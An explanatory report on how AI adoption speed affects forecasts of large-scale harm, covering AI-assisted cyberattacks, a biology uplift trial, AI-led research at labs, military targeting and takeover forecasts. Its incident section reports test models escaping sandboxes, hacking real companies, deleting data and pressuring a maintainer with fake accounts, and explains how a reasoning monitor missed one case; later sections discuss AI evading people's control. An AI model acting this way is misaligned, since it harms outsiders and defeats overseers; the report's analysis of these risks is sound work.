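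The NCSC has also seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. In late November, an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions disrupted its online benefits and pension services for days. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said the attack's speed and nature indicated that the attackers had used AI, according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*. The government hasn't named the tools or the attackers. Regular payments continued, and the department assigned 600 extra staff to its helplines. It found no evidence at first that anyone had lost data.

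### How far real attacks lag behind the tests

Real attacks are still much less sophisticated than the best ones AI models have carried out in tests. The recent attacks the NCSC described exploited old weaknesses, and the AI tools gave attackers no ability that ordinary hackers lacked. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports. In the Zero Energy test, by contrast, models worked out new techniques against a well-protected network.

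Part of the gap comes from the models that attackers use. Most of the attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX that the FBI examined ran on Chinese models, especially cheap ones from DeepSeek, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. AISI removed the Astra models' safeguards and monitoring for its test. A criminal would have to get around both, get into the network from outside and avoid the people guarding it.

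The time between a model succeeding in tests and attackers doing something similar is harder to estimate. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to take over AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. About four months later, in August, attackers were using AI agents against weakly defended organisations. But these attackers had less capable models and relied on ARTEX to organise the work, so they didn't simply copy what Mythos Preview had done. The four-month gap suggests at most that it would be dangerous to assume a lag of years. The most skilled attackers try not to get caught, so they could be much closer to the test results than anyone knows.

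### Can AI help a novice make a virus?

Biological attacks are another harm that needs few users, but they take physical skill as well as information. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could help beginners acquire that skill. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They were given eight weeks in a real laboratory to work on tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading AI models, which ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

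The AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and those with AI became less impressed with it over the weeks.

With only nine successes, though, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36% of the time. People with AI also got further through almost every stage of the work, even when they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. AI could therefore have hindered people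 slightly or helped them substantially, but the models of mid-2025 probably didn't make success ten times as likely.

AISI drew a more worrying conclusion from its own tests, reporting in December 2025 that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been out of reach (DSIT, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). Both findings could be right, since helping a beginner with one procedure is much easier than getting them through a whole series. In the trial, 69% of the AI group managed one of the more basic tasks, compared with 55% of the others.

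The trial doesn't settle the question for newer models. It ran from June to August 2025, and several more generations of models had appeared by late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, because models, specialised biology tools and people's skill at using AI could all improve. On the other hand, a better model still can't do the physical work, and the trial provided a fully equipped laboratory that an attacker would have to set up. The trial didn't test trained biologists, who would more easily spot a model's mistakes.

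The trial does show that even a harm that takes only a few users can involve a delay between having a tool and being able to use it. This kind of delay does not depend on average adoption. The participants had access to AI, training in how to use it and 39 four-hour practice sessions, and about 95% of them still failed.

### Limited release and Project Glasswing

A developer can try to give defenders a head start by letting them use a new model first. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, it gave access to a small group of organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. The group initially included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the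 AI policy think tank IAPS, calls this approach "differential access".

Limited release deliberately slows attackers' access to a model while speeding up adoption by selected defenders. Defence also doesn't always depend on many organisations adopting AI. If Microsoft uses a model to find a flaw in Windows and publishes a fix, a school that has never used AI benefits as soon as it installs the update. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated Mythos Preview on a par with elite security researchers. A few companies like these can repair software that billions of people use.

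The first group left out some important defenders. In April, the US National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing institute had access to Mythos Preview, but CISA, which protects civilian government networks, did not, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. Most hospitals and local councils were never likely to be included, and many of them run old or unusual software that no large company will repair for them.

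Limited release also works only while other developers lack a similar model. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. Epoch AI still judged Mythos Preview much better at exploiting flaws, so Anthropic's limited release did keep some ability out of general use.

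### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner describes an "adaptation buffer", which is the time defenders have to prepare for a dangerous capability. It starts when people can clearly see the capability coming and ends when it is widely available. Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks governments should use this time to strengthen their defences instead of trying to keep the capability out of the wrong hands forever.

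Her reason is that any given level of capability quickly becomes cheaper to reach, even though training the most advanced model becomes more expensive each year. She estimates that something that needed a world-class computing centre can often run on a good gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. A government can keep track of a few huge computing centres, but not of every laptop. Inspectors trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons can at least look for enriched uranium, as the Knight First Amendment Institute points out, but a copied model leaves nothing comparable to look for.

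The buffer for the latest hacking abilities may be short. AISI thinks open-weight models could match the Astra models' abilities sometime in 2027, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. If so, defenders have one to thirteen months from the announcement of the Zero Energy result. A fairer starting point might be August 2026, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Counting from August, the buffer would be about five to sixteen months.

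Defenders get more time if developers delay the release of open-weight models or if researchers warn them earlier. A forecast that comes six months sooner gives defenders as much extra time as a release that comes six months later, and it doesn't require every developer in the world to cooperate. But an early forecast is useful only if people act on it, and it can be too optimistic. AISI's own experts expected Zero Energy to hold out for much longer than it did.

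Attackers don't always have to wait for open-weight models. In autumn 2026, Amazon recorded AI agents stealing the passwords and keys to other people's AI accounts, then using those accounts to pay for further thefts. A stolen account gives a criminal access to a commercial model. The model's safeguards still apply, though, and the developer can end that access by shutting down the account, which isn't possible once someone has downloaded an open-weight model.

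Even when open-weight models catch up with today's best models, defenders could have better ones. In April 2026, AISI estimated that AI's hacking capabilities were doubling every four months, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. At that rate, three doublings in a year would make the defenders' best model eight times as capable, on AISI's measure, as an attacker's model that is a year behind. Only defenders who use the better model get this advantage. The attacker's year-old model is still more than enough to break into a hospital that hasn't adopted AI for security and doesn't install updates promptly.

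Toner acknowledges that the plan could fail. If AI advances very fast, society may have to deal with several new threats at once. Somebody might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

### How slowly defenders replace old systems

Faster attacks make the most difference to careful organisations. Suppose one company installs security updates after 5 days and another takes 60. If attackers need 10 days to exploit a newly announced flaw, the first company is never exposed and the second is exposed for 50 days. If AI lets attackers exploit the flaw in one day, the first company goes from full protection to 4 days of exposure, while the second company's exposure rises by less than a fifth, to 59 days.

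In 2025, the NCSC warned that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in attacks had already fallen to days and could shrink to hours, according to City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK's national infrastructure*. It now tells organisations to deal with flaws within hours and to disconnect old systems they can't update or monitor. Hardly any of its advice is new. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, blames the growing danger partly on weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for far too long, Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review* reports.

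AI can speed up some of this work. The British government used advanced models in two pilot schemes to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in its own systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. But a hospital can't take its appointment system offline whenever a model finds a flaw. Somebody also has to check that the fix doesn't break anything else, which attackers don't have to do because they don't care what breaks.

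Cryptography shows how long such changes can take. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so organisations can't fix them by correcting a few lines of code and will have to switch to post-quantum cryptography. These newer methods, designed to withstand future quantum computers, use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses.

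OpenAI and Anthropic say there is no immediate threat to the public. DT Next's *OpenAI, Anthropic to push forward post-quantum migration to first half of 2027* reports that they told the US government, restricted access to their findings and did not publish their methods. This creates another adaptation buffer, whose length depends on how soon somebody else makes the same discoveries. The companies point out that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing research.

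They plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027. Other organisations will probably take far longer. The last comparable change, from the encryption standard Triple DES to its successor, AES, took 23 years. The security company Qryptonic (2025), which quotes that figure, sells help with the switch and so has an interest in making the job sound difficult, but the figure comes from the US standards agency NIST. NIST expects the switch to post-quantum methods to be much larger.

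Many organisations don't know what cryptography they have to replace, because it is built into their own software, their suppliers' products and cloud services. Computer Weekly's *Industry experts warn crypto infrastructure is 'creaking'* describes a report by specialists from HSBC, Thales and InfoSec Global, who say that listing it all is a major challenge. AI could help with the list, but each supplier still has to update its product, and each customer then has to install the new version.

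An attacker who learned of the weaknesses would need only one system that still used the old methods, so protecting everyone requires almost everyone to switch. Switching late may not be enough, because some attackers copy encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't said which methods are affected, but if the weaknesses let someone read encrypted files, a hospital that switches in 2035 can't protect patient records that a thief copied in 2027.

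## Can serious harm begin with AI companies, governments or armed forces?

Harm can begin with any of them, and some already has. In 2026, models from four AI developers broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests that involved no customers, though the known damage was small. The same year, an AI-enabled targeting system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours. One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school, and people still disagree about whether software contributed. None of these events depended on the share of businesses using AI.

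### Three adopters who may matter most

In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's detailed scenario of how AI might develop, the adopters who matter most are AI companies, the government (especially politicians and their staff) and the military. Other firms also use AI, but most of the Project's case for expecting rapid change depends on adoption by these three.

Labs face few of the usual barriers to adopting AI. *Internal deployment* is a developer's use of its own AI systems, often before release. A lab is its own supplier, so it can skip many of the approvals that Amodei described at large firms. Its staff are also unusually good at using AI, and their work is lightly regulated.

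The Project expects this use to start recursive self-improvement. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose a lab needs twelve months for one advance, and each advance makes its research 50% faster. The second advance takes eight months, the third takes just over five, and an endless series would fit into three years. In practice, something would stop the acceleration, such as a shortage of chips. But if each advance is also 50% harder than the one before, every advance still takes twelve months.

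The Project sees a second feedback loop in government, because AI could influence its own regulation. It also thinks a lab with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans, could use it to get past outside obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. It concedes that AI faces more barriers in industry, especially where the work needs robots and refitted factories.

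Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their AI as Normal Technology guide that self-improvement won't lead to superintelligence, because it wouldn't remove the external limits on building and deploying powerful AI. Some things can be learned only by experimenting on people, as in drug trials or economic policy, and they doubt societies would let developers scale up such experiments quickly. They also wrote in 2025 that AI research was nowhere close to self-improvement. Researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades, so more research may not bring proportionally more progress.

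The two sides disagree less about whether the change would be gradual. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's share of AI research to rise steadily, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect a sudden jump either, but points out that continuous progress can still be dangerously fast.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Their reply is more convincing about medicine than about the AI labs' own work. A new drug has to be tested on patients, but a model that writes training software for its successor mainly needs computers, which the lab already has. If AI research is limited mainly by computing power and good ideas, slow adoption by hospitals and insurers won't delay it much.

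### How much of a lab's research does AI do?

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

Code is only part of research, so Anthropic also estimates how much of the whole job Claude does. It published the first results in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic rates the work on a scale from level 0, where people work without AI, to level 5, where AI works without people. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a brief request while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August,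 up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did not reach level 5 on any of it.

These figures are rough. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI-generated work is risky. A model could overrate its contribution or miss the conversation in which a person had the important idea.

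Even so, AI adoption has been much slower at ordinary firms than at Anthropic. Between February and August, the share of American businesses using AI for any purpose rose from 17.5% to about 21.8%, which gives a growth rate k of about 0.5 per year in the logistic formula. The rise in the share of research that Claude leads gives a k of at least 7, more than ten times as high. This comparison exaggerates the difference in willingness to adopt AI, because a better model could move a great deal of work from level 3 to level 4 at once. But Anthropic also uses AI far more intensively than the American workforce as a whole, which used generative AI for only about 6% of its working hours in spring 2026.

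Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and described them as some of the earliest adopters of AI, so it doesn't claim to be typical (Anthropic, 2025).

In one Anthropic experiment in AI-led research, nine AI agents worked on an open-ended safety problem for over 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. By the project's measure, they closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. But the agents could check their progress against a score, which researchers on many problems don't have.

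### METR's assessment

Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 key staff. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

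On Anthropic's own index of test scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributes roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but is very unsure of that number too. Together, the two estimates imply that progress was 90% faster than before, and that AI use accounted for about 70 of those 90 percentage points. METR is confident that the speed-up wasn't caused by faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models.

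The gain in progress is tiny compared with the gain in code. Demirer and colleagues found something similar on GitHub, where AI increased the amount of code much more than the number of software releases. In an extreme case from a discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, researchers spend half their time coding, and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If coding became instantaneous, they could finish at most twice as many projects, and so write at most twice as much code. Anthropic's code output has grown far more than that. Either AI has sped up the other work as well, or researchers now write much more code for each idea they test.

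In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model gave much higher estimates of AI's effect, reporting that they were about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into them and faster employees don't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

METR's own estimate could also be too high. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 might have been unusually slow. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

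Outsiders could easily have missed the speed-up. The models behind it were unreleased, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. Customers' caution could not have slowed the use of the unreleased models, because customers didn't have access to them.

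Readers also have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the removal makes METR's work harder to check, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. But he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

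Faster progress doesn't necessarily make an AI lab dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

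The evidence strongly supports the AI Futures Project's claim that labs adopt AI faster than other firms, but it gives weaker support to the prediction of runaway self-improvement. People still direct the research, and a lab that has doubled its speed once may not double it again if the remaining problems are harder. METR also studied only one company.

If a model sabotaged its successor or misused its access, the lab's own monitoring would have to catch it. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. An automated monitor checked every action in advance and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 over the month. Each week, a second system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work for further automated review, and people saw only about 50 of the most serious. No human staff could read everything that 30,000 agents do,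 but this arrangement may be adequate if the automated reviewers choose those 50 well.

### Models that broke into real systems during tests

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI later paused some of its training.

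Anthropic then looked through 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The company disclosed a fourth on September 9. All four happened in hacking exercises in which a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

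| Model | What it did | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Attacked an outsider's machine after eight failed attempts to quit the exercise | It gained administrator access, viewed one person's information and changed settings |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name | It reached a database with several hundred rows and deleted records |
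| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package | The package ran on 15 systems, and the model entered a security company's database |
| Unreleased research model | Looked for other targets on the internet | It broke into one company's application, then stopped |

Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty setup, since the models had been told that everything was simulated. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models were also at fault. They tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and continued with the task even when it might hurt someone.

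Mythos 5 is the clearest example. Early in the run, it wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the calendar showed 2026. When researchers reran parts of the test with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The unreleased model stopped by itself, but this may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

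In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the result may not predict how they would act on the real internet.

Anthropic found no sign that the models had hidden their actions or pursued goals beyond the exercise. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious. The incidents are therefore good evidence that a model can harm outsiders while doing what it was told, though they do little to suggest that models are trying to seize power.

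They also exposed a weakness in monitoring. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour, but a monitor that reads models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's insistence that nothing was real. This matters for the 30,000 agents inside the company because most of the later review of their work is automated.

In a July test, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, with the model's safeguards against hacking turned off, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. AISI reported in October that no harm resulted. When AISI replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. Yet when AISI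 asked the model separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful.

Meta and Google have also confirmed similar cases. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and an Indian newspaper reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies. When only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler advised that two disclosures did not establish an industry pattern, though the risk was no longer hypothetical. Cases at four developers look more like a pattern, particularly since the companies built and trained their models separately.

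The four developers' models did little damage compared with criminals. They broke into at least nine organisations, while the seven ARTEX suspects in South Korea allegedly attacked more than 90. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed the break-ins. In SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the lawyer Ilia Kolochenko warns that a victim's complaint could still lead to a criminal investigation.

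Some of the causes are easy to fix. A developer can close an internet connection, state which systems are off limits and watch tests as they run, without waiting for millions of users to change their habits. But accidentally connecting a model to the internet could do far more damage as models improve. Anthropic's models mostly used basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened network in AISI's Zero Energy test.

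### Governments adopt AI unevenly

Individual officials seem to have taken up AI quickly. The AI Futures Project cites a survey from 2025 in which 51% of government employees used it "daily or several times a week". That is surprisingly high, given that Gallup found only 8% of all American employees using AI daily in mid-2025. However, the 51% includes people who use AI a few times a week, and the survey may also have reached unusually keen users.

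Government institutions are often much slower to adopt new technology. The ageing air traffic control system is one example, and even the AI Futures Project mentions government archives that have resisted moving to computers.

Officials can use AI even where their institutions adopt it slowly, because a civil servant can open a chatbot without replacing the department's software. Slow adoption does limit some harms. For example, an AI system can't wrongly cut off a million people's benefits until a ministry connects it to the payment system, which may take years of procurement and testing. But slow adoption offers much less protection against a bad decision by a senior official who consults a chatbot, and one order signed by a minister can affect more people than thousands of clerks who use AI to summarise letters. Someone may have consulted a chatbot in this way over the American tariffs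 in 2025.

Slow adoption by government can also increase the danger from outside government. Agencies, like firms, leave their networks more exposed to hackers when they adopt AI slowly, and regulators who rarely use AI may not understand what a lab tells them.

### Maven and the school in Minab

Maven is an AI-enabled system from the data company Palantir that helps the American military find and select targets. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, Newsweek reported in November.

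The rate alone doesn't show how carefully people checked the targets. If 50 analysts were on duty at all times, one of them could have spent 72 minutes on each target, and planners may have chosen many targets before the war. But a given error rate is deadlier when a force strikes faster. If 1% of targets are mistakes, a force that strikes 100 a day makes one mistake a day, and a force that strikes 1,000 makes ten. The faster force also has less time to learn from one mistake before it makes the next.

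One strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

Outdated intelligence can mislead people as easily as it misleads software, so the strike might have happened without Maven. Software could still have contributed by presenting an old record as a current target, or by producing targets faster than anyone could check them. Investigators would need to know when the record was last updated, who saw the warnings and how long the reviewers had to check the target to tell these explanations apart, and outsiders don't have this information.

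Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. If a human does decide, that is an important safeguard, though its value depends on whether that person has enough time and information to refuse. Amodei's uncertainty also shows how little control developers may have once a military customer builds their model into another company's system.

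The armed forces don't generally adopt technology quickly. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, nine years before the war with Iran, though it used earlier versions in the meantime. The US Air Force relied on eight-inch floppy disks in part of its nuclear command system until 2019. In 2025, the Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, earlier than in the AI Futures Project's scenario, which had not expected such contracts until late 2026. But the sum was less than a thousandth of the department's yearly budget, and a contract doesn't show how much anyone uses the technology.

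Slow procurement can delay a system like Maven, but it doesn't limit how heavily commanders use it once they have it. A military counts as one adopter whether it strikes ten targets a day or a thousand.

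## How much time does slow adoption add to forecasts of large-scale harm?

Slow adoption adds roughly four to ten years to the forecast date of a harm that happens only once half of firms use a new AI ability, but very little if a single group could do the damage. The forecast date is the date when AI becomes capable of the harm, plus the time until enough people use it in the way the harm requires. Two forecasters who expect the same technology in the same year can therefore expect large-scale harm decades apart if they disagree about how long adoption will take.

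### Scott Alexander's estimates

In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25% chance that it arrives by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He dates his other estimates from its arrival.

| What happens after AGI | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
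|---|---|---|---|
| AI does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | no figure |
| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI could fit a century of technological progress into a year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| People could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

Alexander calls the wait until AI does half of knowledge-work jobs the "diffusion gap". He gives no 75% figure for it because he thinks other changes would have made the idea of diffusion obsolete by then.

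He bases his ten-year median on the personal computer, which he says took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. He halves that figure because AI has spread faster so far. The gap could be shorter if AGI installs itself, or longer because of regulation, which accounts for almost all the probability he puts on more than ten years. But he points out that regulators delayed even Waymo's self-driving taxis by only about five years.

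The comparison with the PC may underestimate how long AI adoption will take. A clerk with a PC on the desk counted as a user, whereas Alexander's gap closes only when AI does half of the jobs itself, which takes much more reorganisation. But AGI as he defines it could usually do the clerk's whole job, which a PC never could, so adoption might also be faster.

Alexander expects stronger AI systems to arrive before weaker ones have finished spreading. His median estimate is four years from AGI to superhuman AI and ten years for the diffusion gap, the time from AGI until AI does most knowledge work. If AGI arrived in 2034 and both medians held, AI would surpass the top geniuses in 2038, but people would still do most knowledge work until 2044. A survey in 2041 might show adoption rising steadily, as surveys do today, while AI companies were running systems more capable than any human expert.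 Firms that had spent years learning how the weaker system failed could then receive the stronger one in a software update.

Superhuman AI is likely to come first, but this is far from certain. A rough estimate of the chance is about two in three. This comes from fitting a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve with a long tail of slow outcomes, to each set of figures and assuming the two gaps are independent.

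Alexander's medians are also later than the dates in his most likely scenario because they allow for the possibility of very long delays, so they shouldn't be read as a timetable. Adding ten years to 2034 gives 2044, but his most likely scenario has AGI in 2031 and AI doing more than half of jobs by the late 2030s.

### Does the point of no return wait for adoption?

Alexander defines the "point of no return" as the moment when people would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. The AI might be able to eliminate humanity immediately, or AI might control so much of the government and economy that people could no longer coordinate to change course. Extinction wouldn't necessarily follow. Given companies' current safety efforts, he estimates a 20% chance that the first AIs to reach this point would want to eliminate humanity.

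He thinks the point of no return probably requires either superhuman AI in wide use or a much stronger AI with some unknown amount of use. If it requires wide use, slow adoption delays it. But an AI extremely good at persuasion could talk people out of stopping it before it had spread widely. The 3 and 10 years here match those for the diffusion gap, but he calls his numbers a "hand-wavey" combination of his other estimates, so the match is weak evidence that one depends on the other.

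Slow adoption could also hold back the strongest AI systems. Engineers usually need experience with one generation of technology before they can invent the next. If each generation takes more than a year to spread, no AI, however intelligent, could fit a century of progress into one year. Alexander takes this argument seriously, but notes that technological progress has sped up by several orders of magnitude since ancient times.

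Slow adoption could also deprive people of a warning. Alexander gives a 50% chance that, before the point of no return, some AI disaster will frighten people as much as the September 11 attacks did. A flawed AI can cause such a disaster only if somebody has put it in charge of something dangerous. If organisations are slow to do that, the first AI able to cause a catastrophe might still be inside a laboratory, and might be intelligent enough to wait. The extra years are less useful if nothing in them prompts people to prepare.

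Even the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario includes a lag between superintelligence and mass death. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explains that in its worse ending superintelligence arrives in 2027 but kills most people only in 2030. In between, the company and the government put the AI to work, and robots build more robots. The AI does not hurry, and first makes sure that it can survive without people.

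The delay from slow adoption is mostly construction time, and competition between the United States and China shortens it because each country fears what the other will do if it holds back. People also have less time to respond than the delay suggests. By 2030 they may still formally approve decisions, but they have little real power.

### What both camps agree on

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades, but they give no number for Alexander's table. When the *AI 2027* team asks them what 2027 will look like, they answer that it will be much like 2025. In their guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, they write that detailed scenarios for 2035 or 2045 are meaningful only to people who already expect superintelligence.

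Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that developers can't build "strong AGI" in a laboratory, because it will have to learn from use in the real world. If so, slow adoption delays the capability itself, and there is no long period in which a laboratory has strong AGI while everyone else is still adopting something weaker. They make this argument in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with Lifland and two other *AI 2027* authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, which Asterisk published in November 2025.

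The statement defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, with industries handing tasks over to AI gradually as they become convinced it is reliable and build what they need to use it. The *AI 2027* side adds that AI might stop being normal somewhat before then.

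Both sides also agree that if developers build and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the result won't be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful. They think this scenario is very unlikely, and expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

Both sides predict today's slow adoption, so it can't show which is right. The statement came out of a two-day workshop whose participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. None of the five would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

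They also agree that rapid, secret gains in capability would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, because secrecy would prevent oversight and coordination. This danger would begin within the organization developing the system, so a forecast of it can't add several years for businesses to adopt the system.

### How the AI 2027 authors' dates have moved

Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI moved from 2028, when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, to 2030 in the joint statement that November. Over the same period, Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2035 and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033.

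The dates then moved closer again. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* brought forward its forecasts of AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by about a year and a half. That would put Lifland's median at about 2033. The project's August update made small further changes. A reader's comment on it gives Kokotajlo's new median as November 2028, with a 23% chance by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo's median is therefore roughly the same as his original one, while Lifland's is about two years later than his original.

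These forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible and that governments don't intervene to slow it down. A new law that slowed development could make them wrong even if they are right about the technology.

The August update's simplest method forecasts when AI will automate coding, which the Project expects to happen earlier. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. The AI Futures Project explains that the method tracks how much AI speeds programmers up. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes them twice as fast, a gain equal to 1 times their unaided speed, and that this gain doubles every five months. He expects the milestone when programmers work at about 20 times their unaided speed, a gain of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the milestone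 in spring 2028.

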